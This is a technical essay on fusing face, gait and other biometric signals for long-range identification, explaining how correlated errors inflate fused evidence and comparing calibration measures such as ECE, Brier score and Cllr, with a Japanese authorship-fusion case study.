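When the face image is good, the method gives most of the weight to the first expert, which learns to rely on the face. The weight shifts to the second expert, which relies more on gait and body shape, when the image is poor. Both experts receive all the scores, so the method can learn from how the scores depend on one another. But training penalises a stranger's fused score only if it is above 0, and a genuine match's only if it is below 3. The size of a score that meets its limit doesn't affect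 training, so a fused score of 3 has no fixed meaning as evidence.

FusionAgent chooses which models to run at all. As Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FusionAgent*, describe it, a small AI model that handles both images and text examines the clip and selects a first recognition model, the *anchor*. The anchor returns its best candidate. The agent then either answers or calls another model, so its choice of the second signal can depend on the result of the first. Finally, a formula combines the scores:

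fused score = (anchor's score + sum of z × s over the chosen models) ÷ (1 + number of chosen models)

Each chosen model, including the anchor, contributes its score s times the z-score z for its own highest-scoring candidates and nothing for the others. This widens the gap between the leading candidates and the rest, whether or not the evidence identifying the leaders is strong.

### How much fusion improves accuracy

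In BRIAR's main test, FarSight had to recognise 424 people in 1,619 tracks filmed under difficult conditions, mostly from long distances or steep angles. The galleries also contained 675 other people. The quality-guided mixture and FusionAgent were both tested on three smaller public datasets, CCVID, MEVID and LTCC. CCVID has 151 people and mostly clear frontal faces. MEVID has 54 people and LTCC has 75, and their face images are much poorer.

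The table compares the best single model with the fused system. The first column of results shows the share of genuine pairs accepted, at a false match rate of 0.1% for BRIAR and 1% elsewhere. The second shows how often the right person was in the top 20 (BRIAR) or came first (elsewhere). The third shows the miss rate in open-set search, at a threshold where 1% of searches for unenrolled people return a match. The best single model can differ between columns.

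| Test and system | Genuine pairs accepted | Right person found | Open-set misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIAR, face visible: FarSight | 66.4% → 83.1% | 93.2% → 95.5% | 57.1% → 44.9% |
| BRIAR, face unusable: FarSight | 61.2% → 65.0% | 90.6% → 91.0% | 78.3% → 69.3% |
| CCVID: quality-guided mixture | 75.7% → 76.2% | 94.0% → 94.1% | 13.0% → 12.3% |
| CCVID: FusionAgent | 75.7% → 85.9% | 94.0% → 93.4% | 13.0% → 10.1% |
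| MEVID: quality-guided mixture | 34.7% → 32.9% | 52.5% → 55.7% | 67.8% → 64.6% |
| MEVID: FusionAgent | 34.7% → 34.9% | 52.5% → 54.7% | 67.8% → 58.6% |
| LTCC: quality-guided mixture | 37.0% → 35.0% | 74.8% → 73.8% | 59.7% → 64.3% |
| LTCC: FusionAgent | 37.0% → 37.0% | 74.8% → 75.5% | 59.7% → 50.0% |

The case for fusion is strongest in the first row. When faces were visible, fusion cut the share of genuine pairs that FarSight missed from 33.6% to 16.9%, with no increase in false matches. Rejecting that improvement because the signals might be correlated would be a mistake. The smaller tests are less conclusive because their open-set miss rates varied by several points, often seven or more on MEVID and LTCC, depending on which people the testers treated as not enrolled.

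Adding a weak signal can also make identification less accurate. In the first version of FarSight, the gait and body models each missed more than 96% of people in open-set search. Fusing them with the face model raised the miss rate from 69.7% to 79.2%, even when faces were visible. The quality-guided mixture had a similar problem on LTCC, where the face model accepted only 2.4% of genuine pairs. Without the face model, a mixture of two body models accepted 38.1%, slightly more than either alone. *Flexibility Has a Price* reports a more extreme case, in which preparing the iris images differently raised the error rate of a face, iris and hand combination from 0.51% to 10.40%.

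Weighting signals by quality is most useful when one signal fails. In a BRIAR test by Zhu, Su and colleagues in which faces were visible, the best single model accepted 66.5% of genuine pairs, a plain average of z-scores 78.5%, a learned weighted sum 84.0% and a quality-guided mixture 84.5%, so nearly all of the gain was possible without estimating quality. When faces were unusable, the plain average accepted only 51.1%, less than the 61.0% for gait alone, while the quality-guided mixture accepted 67.9%.

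Choosing models clip by clip also works well, at least on material similar to the training data. When Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested agents on LTCC, one trained on LTCC itself accepted 37.0% of genuine pairs, and one trained on MEVID, whose images are similar, accepted 36.1%. One trained on CCVID, where faces are clear, accepted only 7.7%.

The best long-range results are much worse than those for good photographs. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) report in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that the best systems miss only 0.13% of people when comparing border photographs with 12.4 million visa photographs. FarSight, using its fused score, missed 44.9% in galleries of fewer than 900 people. In a separate BRIAR test of face recognition by NIST, FarSight missed 32% and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%.

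A face filmed from far away may provide little information to fuse with other signals. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers from up to 100 metres away, in two sessions several weeks apart. At 100 metres without a zoom lens, a face measured about 18 by 22 pixels. From a third-floor camera, four face models had equal error rates (where the false match rate equals the miss rate) of 37% to 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a zoom lens, the same models missed fewer than 2% of genuine pairs at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 1%. The better lens improved results far more than fusion did in any test in the table.

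The gait models did little better than the unaided face models. The best ranked the right person first less than 30% of the time. On footage from the ground-floor cameras, one was right only about 3% of the time, while guessing would be right 1.4% of the time. FarSight's gait model did much better on BRIAR, but Liu and colleagues had trained it on other footage from the same collections. GaitFace contains no fused results, so it does not show whether combining two such weak signals would help.

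### What the accuracy figures leave out

All the results in the table come from accuracy tests that cannot detect overstated scores. None of the three systems (FarSight, the quality-guided mixture and FusionAgent) was built to state the strength of evidence correctly. FusionAgent, for example, is rewarded in training for valid calls to its models, correct answers and four accuracy measures, but not for calibration.

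A threshold allows a limited statement about the strength of a match. FarSight accepts 83.1% of genuine pairs with visible faces and 0.1% of impostor pairs, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 831, at least for people and conditions like those in the test. Even then, that ratio may not hold for other people. *Flexibility Has a Price* used one group to set thresholds for a single target false match rate. When applied to another group, those thresholds gave rates of 1.68% for face, 0.84% for speech and 1.37% for the two combined.

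Treating FarSight's three models as independent could greatly overstate the evidence. At the same false match rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of 664 for the face, 663 for gait and 554 for body shape. If a man matches on all three, multiplying these ratios gives about 244 million. But if every stranger who matches on one model also matches on the other two, the correct ratio is at most 554. With a million equally likely candidates, a ratio of 244 million would make him almost certainly the right man, while a ratio of 554 would leave the chance below 1 in 1,800.

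The published error rates are not enough to determine which figure is closer, because they do not include how often a stranger passes all three models at once. If the models were independent, that would happen once in a billion comparisons. The BRIAR test allows fewer than 3 million comparisons, which is enough to detect a heavy overlap in the models' errors but far too few to confirm a rate that low.

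## Why separate signals fail on the same person

A stranger who passes FarSight's face model may be more likely than other strangers to pass its gait and body models too, depending on why he passed. If his face just happens to resemble the wanted man's, that doesn't mean he walks like him. But if he passed because the footage was poor, or because he is the wanted man's brother, the same cause may affect all three models.

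### Bad footage and swapped tracks

Distance, blur and a steep camera angle remove detail from the whole picture. A blurred clip loses the facial features that distinguish one man from another, and it also hides how he walks. When two clips show the same man, the face and gait comparisons therefore tend to fail together, so low scores on both from one bad clip are not two separate reasons to rule him out. A stranger may also pass both comparisons if poor images keep only the features that many people share.

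Suppose that a tenth of all clips are bad and that these produce all the false matches. On a bad clip, 1 stranger in 100 passes the face model and 1 in 100 passes the gait model, while on a good clip nobody passes either. Each model then has an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, so the product rule predicts that 1 stranger in a million passes both. Even if the two models err independently on bad clips, 1 stranger in 10,000 passes both there. That makes 1 in 100,000 overall, ten times the prediction. In general, if a share f of the comparisons produces all the false matches, k signals accept the same stranger

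(1/f)^(k − 1)

times as often as the product rule predicts. With three models and f = 0.1, the factor is 100.

This kind of dependence disappears if the system measures the quality of each clip and uses the error rates for that quality. If the right man always passes, each match on a bad clip has a likelihood ratio of 100 rather than 1,000, and multiplying the two ratios gives the correct value of 10,000. FarSight also estimates quality, but only to weight its models.

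*Studies of Biometric Fusion*, a NIST study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2006), lists hurried or uncooperative subjects and incompetent operators among the causes of poor image quality. Any of these can spoil both a face photograph and a fingerprint, even though separate devices record them.

A tracking error can lead an operator to the wrong person even when every recognition model is right. Suppose a track begins on the wanted man and the tracker then switches it to a stranger. The track still contains the wanted man's face, walk and build, so the models for all three report a match, and the operator sees a box around the stranger. The models' agreement is no evidence that the tracker was right, because none of them checks the tracking. If 1 in 1,000 strangers' tracks contained footage of the wanted man, and the models matched those tracks as readily as genuine ones, the combined likelihood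 ratio could not exceed 1,000, however many models were used.

A mislabelled gallery entry has a similar effect. If someone enrols footage of the wrong man under the wanted man's name, every model will correctly match that man to his footage and so misidentify him as the wanted man.

### Relatives, look-alikes and shared phones

Brothers often resemble each other in face, build and voice. Suppose an unrelated stranger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of three independent comparisons with a wanted man, while the man's brother has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. The brother then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely matching on all three, which is about the same as the chance that at least one of a million strangers does. He is also more likely than most of those strangers to be where an operator is looking for the wanted man.

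Sex, age and ancestry can also make signals fail on the same person. If each of three signals can falsely match only men to the wanted man, and half of the candidates are men, f is 1/2 and all three signals accept the same stranger four times as often as the product rule predicts. If they can falsely match only young men of his ancestry, who make up 1 in 20 candidates, this happens 400 times as often as predicted.

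In a region where nearly everyone shares the wanted man's ancestry, ancestry hardly distinguishes one candidate from another, so it no longer causes separate signals to falsely match the same person. But each signal's false match rate is higher there than it would be in a test on a mixed population.

A shared phone can link the errors in voice and location evidence. Suppose the wanted man's brother makes a call on a phone they share. A voice program finds a fair resemblance to the wanted man, and an antenna record puts the phone near the road. If the alternative caller is a random stranger, the voice and the phone record might each have a likelihood ratio of 100, or 10,000 together. If the alternative is the brother, who sounds similar and uses the same phone, both ratios and their product may be close to 1. The figure of 10,000 is right only if nobody else in the household could have made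 the call. The two signals are even more closely linked if an analyst listened to the call only because of the phone's number.

### The claim that different traits are independent

In the mid-2000s, many researchers combined fingerprints with photographs of faces, a pairing for which most of these causes are weak. Tulyakov and Govindaraju, in *Utilizing Independence of Multimodal Biometric Matchers*, argued that scores from different traits are statistically independent because "there is no connection of fingerprint features to face features". They accepted that image quality can link the scores of programs that process the same input, but did not think this applied to separate sensors.

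The assumption lets a designer estimate one curve for each signal's scores, which takes fewer examples than estimating how common every combination of scores is. Tulyakov and Govindaraju proved that the error of the separate curves shrinks faster as the number of examples grows. If the curves have two derivatives, ten times as many examples reduce the average squared error by a factor of about 6.3 for separate curves and 4.6 for a joint estimate of two signals.

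They also simulated independent scores. With 300 training examples, the separate curves gave an error rate 2.0% above the lowest possible, compared with 5.2% for the joint estimate. On real face and fingerprint scores from 517 people, the two methods were about equally accurate.

That experiment relied on the signals being independent without testing whether they were, and it was too small to test this among high scores. If each signal had a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and the signals were independent, we would expect an average of only 0.27 joint false matches among the experiment's 266,772 impostor pairs. In later work, Tulyakov and Govindaraju studied another kind of dependence, between the scores that one program gives to different candidates, and argued that fusion must account for it. For example, a bad clip could lower all of a program's scores.

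In *Serial fusion of multi-modal biometric systems*, Marcialis, Mastinu and Roli (2024) measured correlations between scores in the same NIST collection. Correlations between face and fingerprint scores were close to zero (−0.13 to −0.02), but they were much higher between a person's left and right index fingers (0.41) and between two face programs (0.70). They also predicted the accuracy of systems that ask for a further comparison when one is inconclusive, using each program's separate error rates and a formula that assumes independence. The formula worked well when each program was weakly correlated with the next, but less well when one face program followed the other.

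Face and voice are closer to the signals used in surveillance. In *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion in Biometric Authentication*, Poh and Bengio tested three face programs and two voice programs on English recordings of 52 people. They averaged the scores of every possible pair of programs under seven test protocols, which gave 70 combinations, 42 of them pairing a face program with a voice program. The correlation between face and voice scores was around zero, while scores from two programs for the same trait were strongly correlated.

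However, correlation alone was a poor guide to how accurate the fused system would be, because the noise in each signal matters as well. Suppose that two programs have the same gap between their average genuine and impostor scores, and that σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the better and the weaker program. Averaging them beats the better program alone if

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ 4 < σ₁²

With no correlation, the weaker program helps if its variance is less than three times that of the better one. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. A noisy enough signal can therefore do harm even if it is independent, while a correlated one can still help if it is nearly as good as the first.

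The near-zero correlations support the claim that face and voice are independent, at least for ordinary scores. They are weaker evidence about rare high scores, since most of the protocols had only 78 genuine and 104 impostor attempts. Most protocols also used only one kind of recording condition, so the correlations leave out much of the effect of varying recording quality.

Even a tiny correlation can matter if false matches are rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI models that applies to any two yes-or-no tests. If the tests have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (not their scores), then

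P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two programs each falsely match 1 in 1,000 strangers, a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors raises the number of strangers who falsely match on both from 1 in a million to 11, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 101. A test with 104 impostor attempts is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. In the earlier example, the bell-shaped scores had a correlation of 0.5 and 54 strangers in a million passed both programs, but the correlation between the errors was only about 0.05.

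### Test subjects with one person's face and another's voice

Recording several traits of the same people is expensive, so researchers have often taken faces from one database and voices from another, then paired each face with a stranger's voice. They call these made-up test subjects *chimeric users*, and usually justify them by saying that the traits are independent. Poh and Bengio (2005), in *Can Chimeric Persons Be Used in Multimodal Biometric Authentication Experiments?*, reject this reasoning. They argue that designers can use the independence assumption to decide how to combine scores, but that it does not justify swapping identities in a test.

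Chimeric users are made by randomly pairing one person's face with another person's voice, which breaks the links that cause shared errors. A face filmed in a bad session may be paired with a voice recorded in a good one. The brother of the man who supplied the face is unrelated to the man who supplied the voice. Even if a face program and a voice program always accepted the same strangers, a test on chimeric users would show their false matches occurring almost independently, and the product rule would appear to work.

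To see whether this matters in practice, Poh and Bengio used video and speech from 295 people, 200 of them enrolled as users. Each of their 21 datasets combined a face program with a voice program. For each dataset, they randomly re-paired faces and voices 1,000 times to create chimeric users, set up the fusion again each time, and measured the average of the false match rate and the miss rate. They then checked whether the result for the real people fell within the middle 95% of the chimeric users' results.

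At a single threshold, the error rate for real people fell outside that range in 2 of the 21 datasets when the system averaged scores, and in 3 when it used a Gaussian mixture. In all five cases it was above the range. With one pair of programs, for example, it was 1.13%, while the chimeric range was 0.30% to 0.93%. When Poh and Bengio varied the weight given to each type of error, the rate for real people fell outside the range at one or more settings in 8 datasets with averaging and 7 with the mixture. They concluded that chimeric users were an inadequate substitute in about a third of the datasets.

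This evidence is suggestive but not strong. About two of the 42 comparisons should fall outside the 95% range by chance. Five did, but four of those involved the same face program. Checking a dataset at many settings also makes it more likely that some result will fall outside the range. Still, the five errors are in the direction we would expect if real people's faces and voices sometimes fail together.

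Ulery and colleagues used chimeric users to measure the dependence between faces and fingerprints. They fused the face and fingerprint scores of 64,867 real people, then did the same after pairing each face with someone else's fingerprint. If the traits were independent, the swap would make no difference. Fusion worked slightly better on the chimeric users, but the difference was small compared with the benefit of fusion, so faces and fingerprints appear to be nearly independent. The product rule was also the most accurate fusion method they tried.

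The study also found that when different fingers of the same person were pressed on a scanner together, their genuine scores were not independent, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.47. According to NIST, adding a face to one fingerprint reduced misses by 64–85% at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, whereas combining different programs on the same images reduced them by only 8–33%.

Testers can therefore reasonably save effort by using chimeric users when other evidence has already shown that two traits are independent. Dorizzi, Garcia-Salicetti and Mellakh, in *Multimodality in BioSecure*, defend them for this case and report that about 100 such subjects are enough to evaluate fusion methods if the statistics are careful. Face and gait scores from one distant clip are different, because the same air, camera angle and tracker affect both. Chimeric users would hide the errors that these shared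 conditions cause in both scores at once, which are the errors a tester needs to find.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Recognition models can also share errors because of how their developers built them. If two models were trained on data with few older women, both may be bad at telling older women apart. If both were adapted from the same pre-trained network, both may miss details that the network discards. These shared errors can occur even when the recording is perfect and the track contains only one person.

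The most detailed measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another set, in which most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Some of the excess may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

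But in the larger group of models, sharing a developer also raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these links. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although no public information connects the two models.

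Kohli, Bugaud and *SynthAVE* (2026) each compared how strongly errors correlate within and between model families. *SynthAVE* used 21 language model configurations to judge product data for online shops.

| Panel | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Bugaud, 17 models | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
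| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 |

(Bugaud calculated the number of votes with a different formula from the other two.)

Models from the same family make more similar errors in all three panels, but errors by models from different families are also far from independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

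The models also shared a bias toward finding contradictions. When all nine were wrong, about half of the mistakes were reports of a contradiction that wasn't there, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce shared errors if each model is often wrong. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models from five families whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the answers from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of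 this overlap came from each model's high error rate.

The same formula gives a more encouraging result for biometric matchers. If two matchers each have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint false matches by 28%, from about 361 to 261 per million strangers. When errors are this rare, nearly all the overlap comes from the correlation, so building models from different data could be well worth the effort. Joint false matches would still be 261 times as common as the product rule predicts.

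Real matchers may or may not have correlations close to these. Every language model in a panel reads the same words, so the panel is more like several face programs examining one photograph than a face program and a gait program. Face programs from different companies may still make the same errors, even if they are highly accurate. But the language model figures cannot show how often a stranger passes all of FarSight's models at once. None of these experiments measure how often a wanted man's brother would pass all three, or how often a track contains footage of two people.

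## Measuring whether a fused score means what it says

A calibration test compares stated probabilities with outcomes in cases where the tester knows the answer. The tester groups cases with similar stated probabilities and calculates the share of each group that turned out true. A *reliability diagram* plots this share against the group's average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is well calibrated, and fall below it at the high end if the system is overconfident. For example, cases given 90% might turn out true only 70% of the time.

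*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 metrics for this kind of comparison. Two of the most common, and a third that forensic scientists prefer, respond very differently when someone multiplies the same evidence into the score several times.

### Scoring twenty comparisons

Suppose a face program compares ten genuine and ten impostor pairs. It reports a match for nine of the genuine pairs and one of the impostor pairs, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a non-match has a ratio of 1/9. A careless designer then runs the program two, three or four times on the same images and multiplies the ratios. The extra runs add no information, but the stated ratio for a match rises to 6,561 and the ratio for a non-match falls to 1/6,561. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the three measures come out as follows (lower is better for all of them):

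| Runs multiplied | Stated ratio for a match | Stated chance that a match is genuine | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 81 | 98.8% | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 729 | 99.86% | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 99.98% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.27 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

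ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average stated probability − share that came true|

In the second row, matches have a stated probability of 98.8%, but only 90% of them are genuine, a gap of 8.8 percentage points. The gap for non-matches is the same size.

The measured error depends on the choice of bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that if half the scores in a bin are too high and half are too low, the average may look perfect. Fixed bins therefore give only a lower bound on the true error, and according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), no default number of bins is best for every case. Smoother methods don't remove the difficulty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can consistently estimate the squared version of the error without assumptions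 about the data.

The number of bins sometimes hardly matters. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that label the parts of an image, tried between 20 and 50 bins. The error changed only slightly for most methods, and their ranking stayed the same.

A more serious problem for identification is that the ECE counts every case equally. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons and gives 1,000 of them a 99% chance of being genuine, when only 10% of those are. An operator would act only on those 1,000, but if the other 999,000 probabilities are correct, the ECE is about 0.001, which looks excellent.

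The ECE also says nothing about whether a system is useful. A program that gave all twenty pairs a 50% chance would have an ECE of 0. The *Brier score* does take usefulness into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for an impostor pair. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, use a standard way of splitting it in two:

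Brier score = average of (q − p)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Here q is a stated probability and p is the share of cases given that probability that came true. The first term measures calibration. The second term is low if the system separates the cases well. It is 0.09 in every row of the table and 0.25 for the program that always answers 50%.

The last two rows score similarly on both measures, although the stated ratio is nine times higher in one than in the other. The Brier score for a single prediction can't exceed 1, and a false match with a stated probability of 99.86% already scores nearly that. When the base rate is low, however, a ninefold difference in the ratio can determine whether an operator believes the match.

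Forensic scientists therefore use the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr, which has no upper limit:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over genuine pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over impostor pairs]

LR is the stated likelihood ratio. The penalty for the one false match is log₂(10), or 3.3, in the first row of the table and 12.7 in the last row. Each further doubling of the ratio would add about 1. The penalties for the nine correct matches shrink slightly, but they are only 0.15 each in the first row. By this measure, multiplying four copies of a useful result is worse than giving every pair a ratio of 1, which provides no evidence and has a Cllr of exactly 1.

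Cllr also splits into discrimination loss and calibration loss. Discrimination loss depends only on how well the scores separate genuine from impostor pairs, so it stays at 0.47 throughout the table. Calibration loss is the remainder, and it rises from 0 to 0.80. Cllr doesn't depend on how many genuine and impostor pairs the tester included, because the formula averages the two groups separately.

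Because Cllr's penalty is unlimited, one impostor pair that a tester mislabels as genuine can dominate the Cllr of an otherwise good system. Nguyen and O'Connor preferred a measure based on the Brier score partly because logarithmic costs grow without limit as probabilities approach zero, where estimates are uncertain.

### Multiplying and averaging

Researchers use the word "ensemble" for systems that combine evidence in different ways, which has caused some confusion about whether combining improves calibration. If two programs each give a 90% chance of a match, with prior odds of 1 to 1, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 81, or a 98.8% chance, while averaging their probabilities gives 90%. The correct answer is 98.8% if the programs are independent, 90% if one is a copy of the other, and about 95% if their scores are bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.5. For partly dependent signals,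 multiplying therefore tends to give too much confidence and averaging too little.

The standard example of multiplying is *naive Bayes*, a classifier that applies the product rule to every feature of a case. Researchers have known for decades that it is overconfident. Nguyen and O'Connor trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on the words of 100,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet had contained a smiley. Naive Bayes did slightly better at the task, scoring 73.8% against 72.9% on a standard accuracy measure (F1). But its calibration error, the square root of the first term in the Brier formula, was 0.105, compared with 0.041 for logistic regression. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities too far towards both 0 and 1.

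*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that examine a microscope slide of a tissue sample region by region, describe each region and then choose a diagnosis. The model that wrote the descriptions often mistook ovarian cancer for a type of lung cancer, and it repeated the mistake across views of the same sample. Two existing systems diagnosed that lung cancer on 50% and 54% of the slides in one collection, although only 5% of the slides had it. Multiplying the evidence from each view counted every repeat of the mistake as new evidence, which led to wrong diagnoses with high confidence. The paper's own method, which discounts the overlap between views, was better calibrated.

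That method treats all the views of a slide as a single observation. If a slide has ten views, each likelihood is raised to the power of 1/10. The method also learns which diagnoses the describing model confuses. Views of ovarian cancer produced the answer "lung" 41% of the time and views of uterine cancer 14% of the time, so "lung" is evidence for ovarian over uterine cancer. Counting ten views as one observation would discard evidence if their errors were partly independent, but it prevents a repeated mistake from producing near-certainty.

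Many studies found that averaging the probabilities of several neural networks improves calibration. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still describes such ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty, but adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, had already explained why. They measured overconfidence as the Brier score minus the score that the system would expect if its own probabilities were right. For two networks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their result becomes

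overconfidence of the average = average overconfidence − ½ × average of (p₁ − p₂)²

The last term is positive whenever the networks disagree, so averaging lowers confidence in those cases. This helps if the networks are overconfident, but if each is already well calibrated, the average must be underconfident.

Their test with photographs in 100 categories shows both effects. Individual networks were right 70.8% of the time and overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098. Averaging them raised accuracy to 78.4% and lowered the ECE to 0.059. Calibrating each network first cut the individual ECE to 0.021, but the average of the calibrated networks had an ECE of 0.132. It was underconfident because each network's confidence matched an accuracy of about 71%, and averaging raised accuracy without raising confidence. Averaging first and then calibrating gave an ECE of 0.034.

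Newer results are mostly consistent with this. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found the same underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found that calibrating each of four image networks separately made their ensemble's ECE worse. Calibrating the networks jointly helped on three of four tasks, often modestly, but could do harm on the fourth.

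These results do not apply directly to a system like FarSight, which combines similarity scores rather than probabilities. But like the naive Bayes results, they support calibrating the output of the whole system, because calibrating its parts is not enough.

### How logistic regression corrects for overlap

Logistic regression can fuse signals and calibrate the result in one step. The designer first collects genuine and impostor pairs that resemble the cases in which the system will be used. These pairs must not have been used to train the recognition programs. Each program then scores every pair, producing one row of scores per pair, such as a face, a gait and a body score.

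The fitting program starts with a set of weights and treats the weighted sum of the scores in each row as a log likelihood ratio. It calculates the loss for these ratios, then adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) describes an older software package for this purpose, which uses a loss very similar to Cllr. If the genuine and impostor groups have equal weight in the fit, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the result is a log likelihood ratio without further correction. Finally, the designer tests the weights on new pairs.

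In the earlier example of four equal signals with a correlation of 0.5, the fit lowers each weight from 2 to 0.8 without anyone having to measure the correlation, because the lower weights reduce the total penalty. An impostor pair that scores 2.5 on all four signals gets a ratio of 160,000 and a penalty of 17.3 with the higher weights, but a ratio of 121 and a penalty of 6.9 with the lower ones. For a genuine pair with the same scores, the lower weights raise the penalty from almost 0 to 0.012. Genuine pairs get these scores 121 times as often as impostors, but the penalty for 121 genuine pairs rises by only about 1.4 in total, while the penalty for one impostor pair falls by 10.4.

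Calibrating each signal separately can't correct for overlap between the signals. A fit to face scores alone will give the face a weight of 2, which is right for a face score on its own. The other three fits will do the same for their signals. Each signal then passes its own calibration test, but adding the four results overstates the log likelihood ratio by a factor of 2.5. More data for the separate fits would not help, because detecting the overlap requires comparing the different signals' scores for the same pair.

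Designers have used both approaches. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* calibrates each trait separately and adds the results, which is fine if the traits are independent. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) combines several programs that all compare the area around the eye, and fits their weights together. Treating those programs' scores as independent would be hard to defend.

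Fitting a single weight to a product's logarithm can also repair the product afterwards. In the four-signal example, this weight would be 0.4, which cancels the inflation factor of 2.5. But a single weight can't change how much the signals count relative to one another, so it would not help with the strong face score and weak gait score that shared most of their noise, where the gait score needed a negative weight.

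One objection to logistic regression is that its weights are hard to interpret. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) calls the method relatively opaque because it does not model the distributions of genuine and impostor scores. An expert using it could tell a court that the likelihood ratio is 121 but could not use plots of the two distributions to show where that number comes from.

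### A worked case: who wrote the blog post?

In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) tried using logistic-regression fusion to assess whether the same person had written both blog posts in a pair. They used two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 authors and split the authors into five groups, so that the weights were always tested on authors not used to fit them.

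Seven systems compared the posts. Five counted features of style, such as pairs of adjacent characters or the character before a comma. The other two used language models to turn each post into a list of numbers and compared the lists. All seven analyzed the same posts and their scores were correlated, so the researchers decided against simply multiplying them and instead fitted weights for all 120 possible combinations of two or more systems.

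| System or combination | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Types of script used | 0.841 |
| Characters before commas | 0.814 |
| Function words | 0.630 |
| Pairs of word classes | 0.542 |
| Language model reading characters | 0.540 |
| Pairs of adjacent characters | 0.471 |
| Language model reading words | 0.388 |
| Best combination of two | 0.346 |
| Best combination of three | 0.329 |
| Best combination of five | 0.325 |
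| All seven | 0.329 |

The best combination had a calibration loss of only 0.033, and its worst mistakes were less extreme than those from fusing only systems that count features. For two different authors, the most misleading ratio in favour of a single author fell from about 135 to about 65. For two posts by the same author, the most misleading ratio improved from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 250.

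Most of the benefit came from the first three systems. The best five included commas and script types, the two weakest systems on their own, but left out word classes and function words, which had done better alone. A weak system can contribute if it picks up something the others miss, though here the last two systems lowered the Cllr by only 0.004.

The study is good evidence that fitted weights can combine correlated scores and remain well calibrated on average. The researchers didn't test multiplication, so the study doesn't show how much worse it would have been. They also didn't publish the fitted weights, which would show how strongly each system was discounted.

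### Where calibration stops

In the same study, one pair of posts by the same author received a likelihood ratio of about 10²⁸, higher than is typical of DNA evidence. The author used commas in a very unusual way in both posts. Ghatpande and colleagues call this ratio "implausibly large" and take it as a sign that the system is unstable. A collection of 2,287 authors is too small to support such a figure, but the ratio had no visible effect on the Cllr, because the Cllr penalizes a same-author pair less as its ratio rises.

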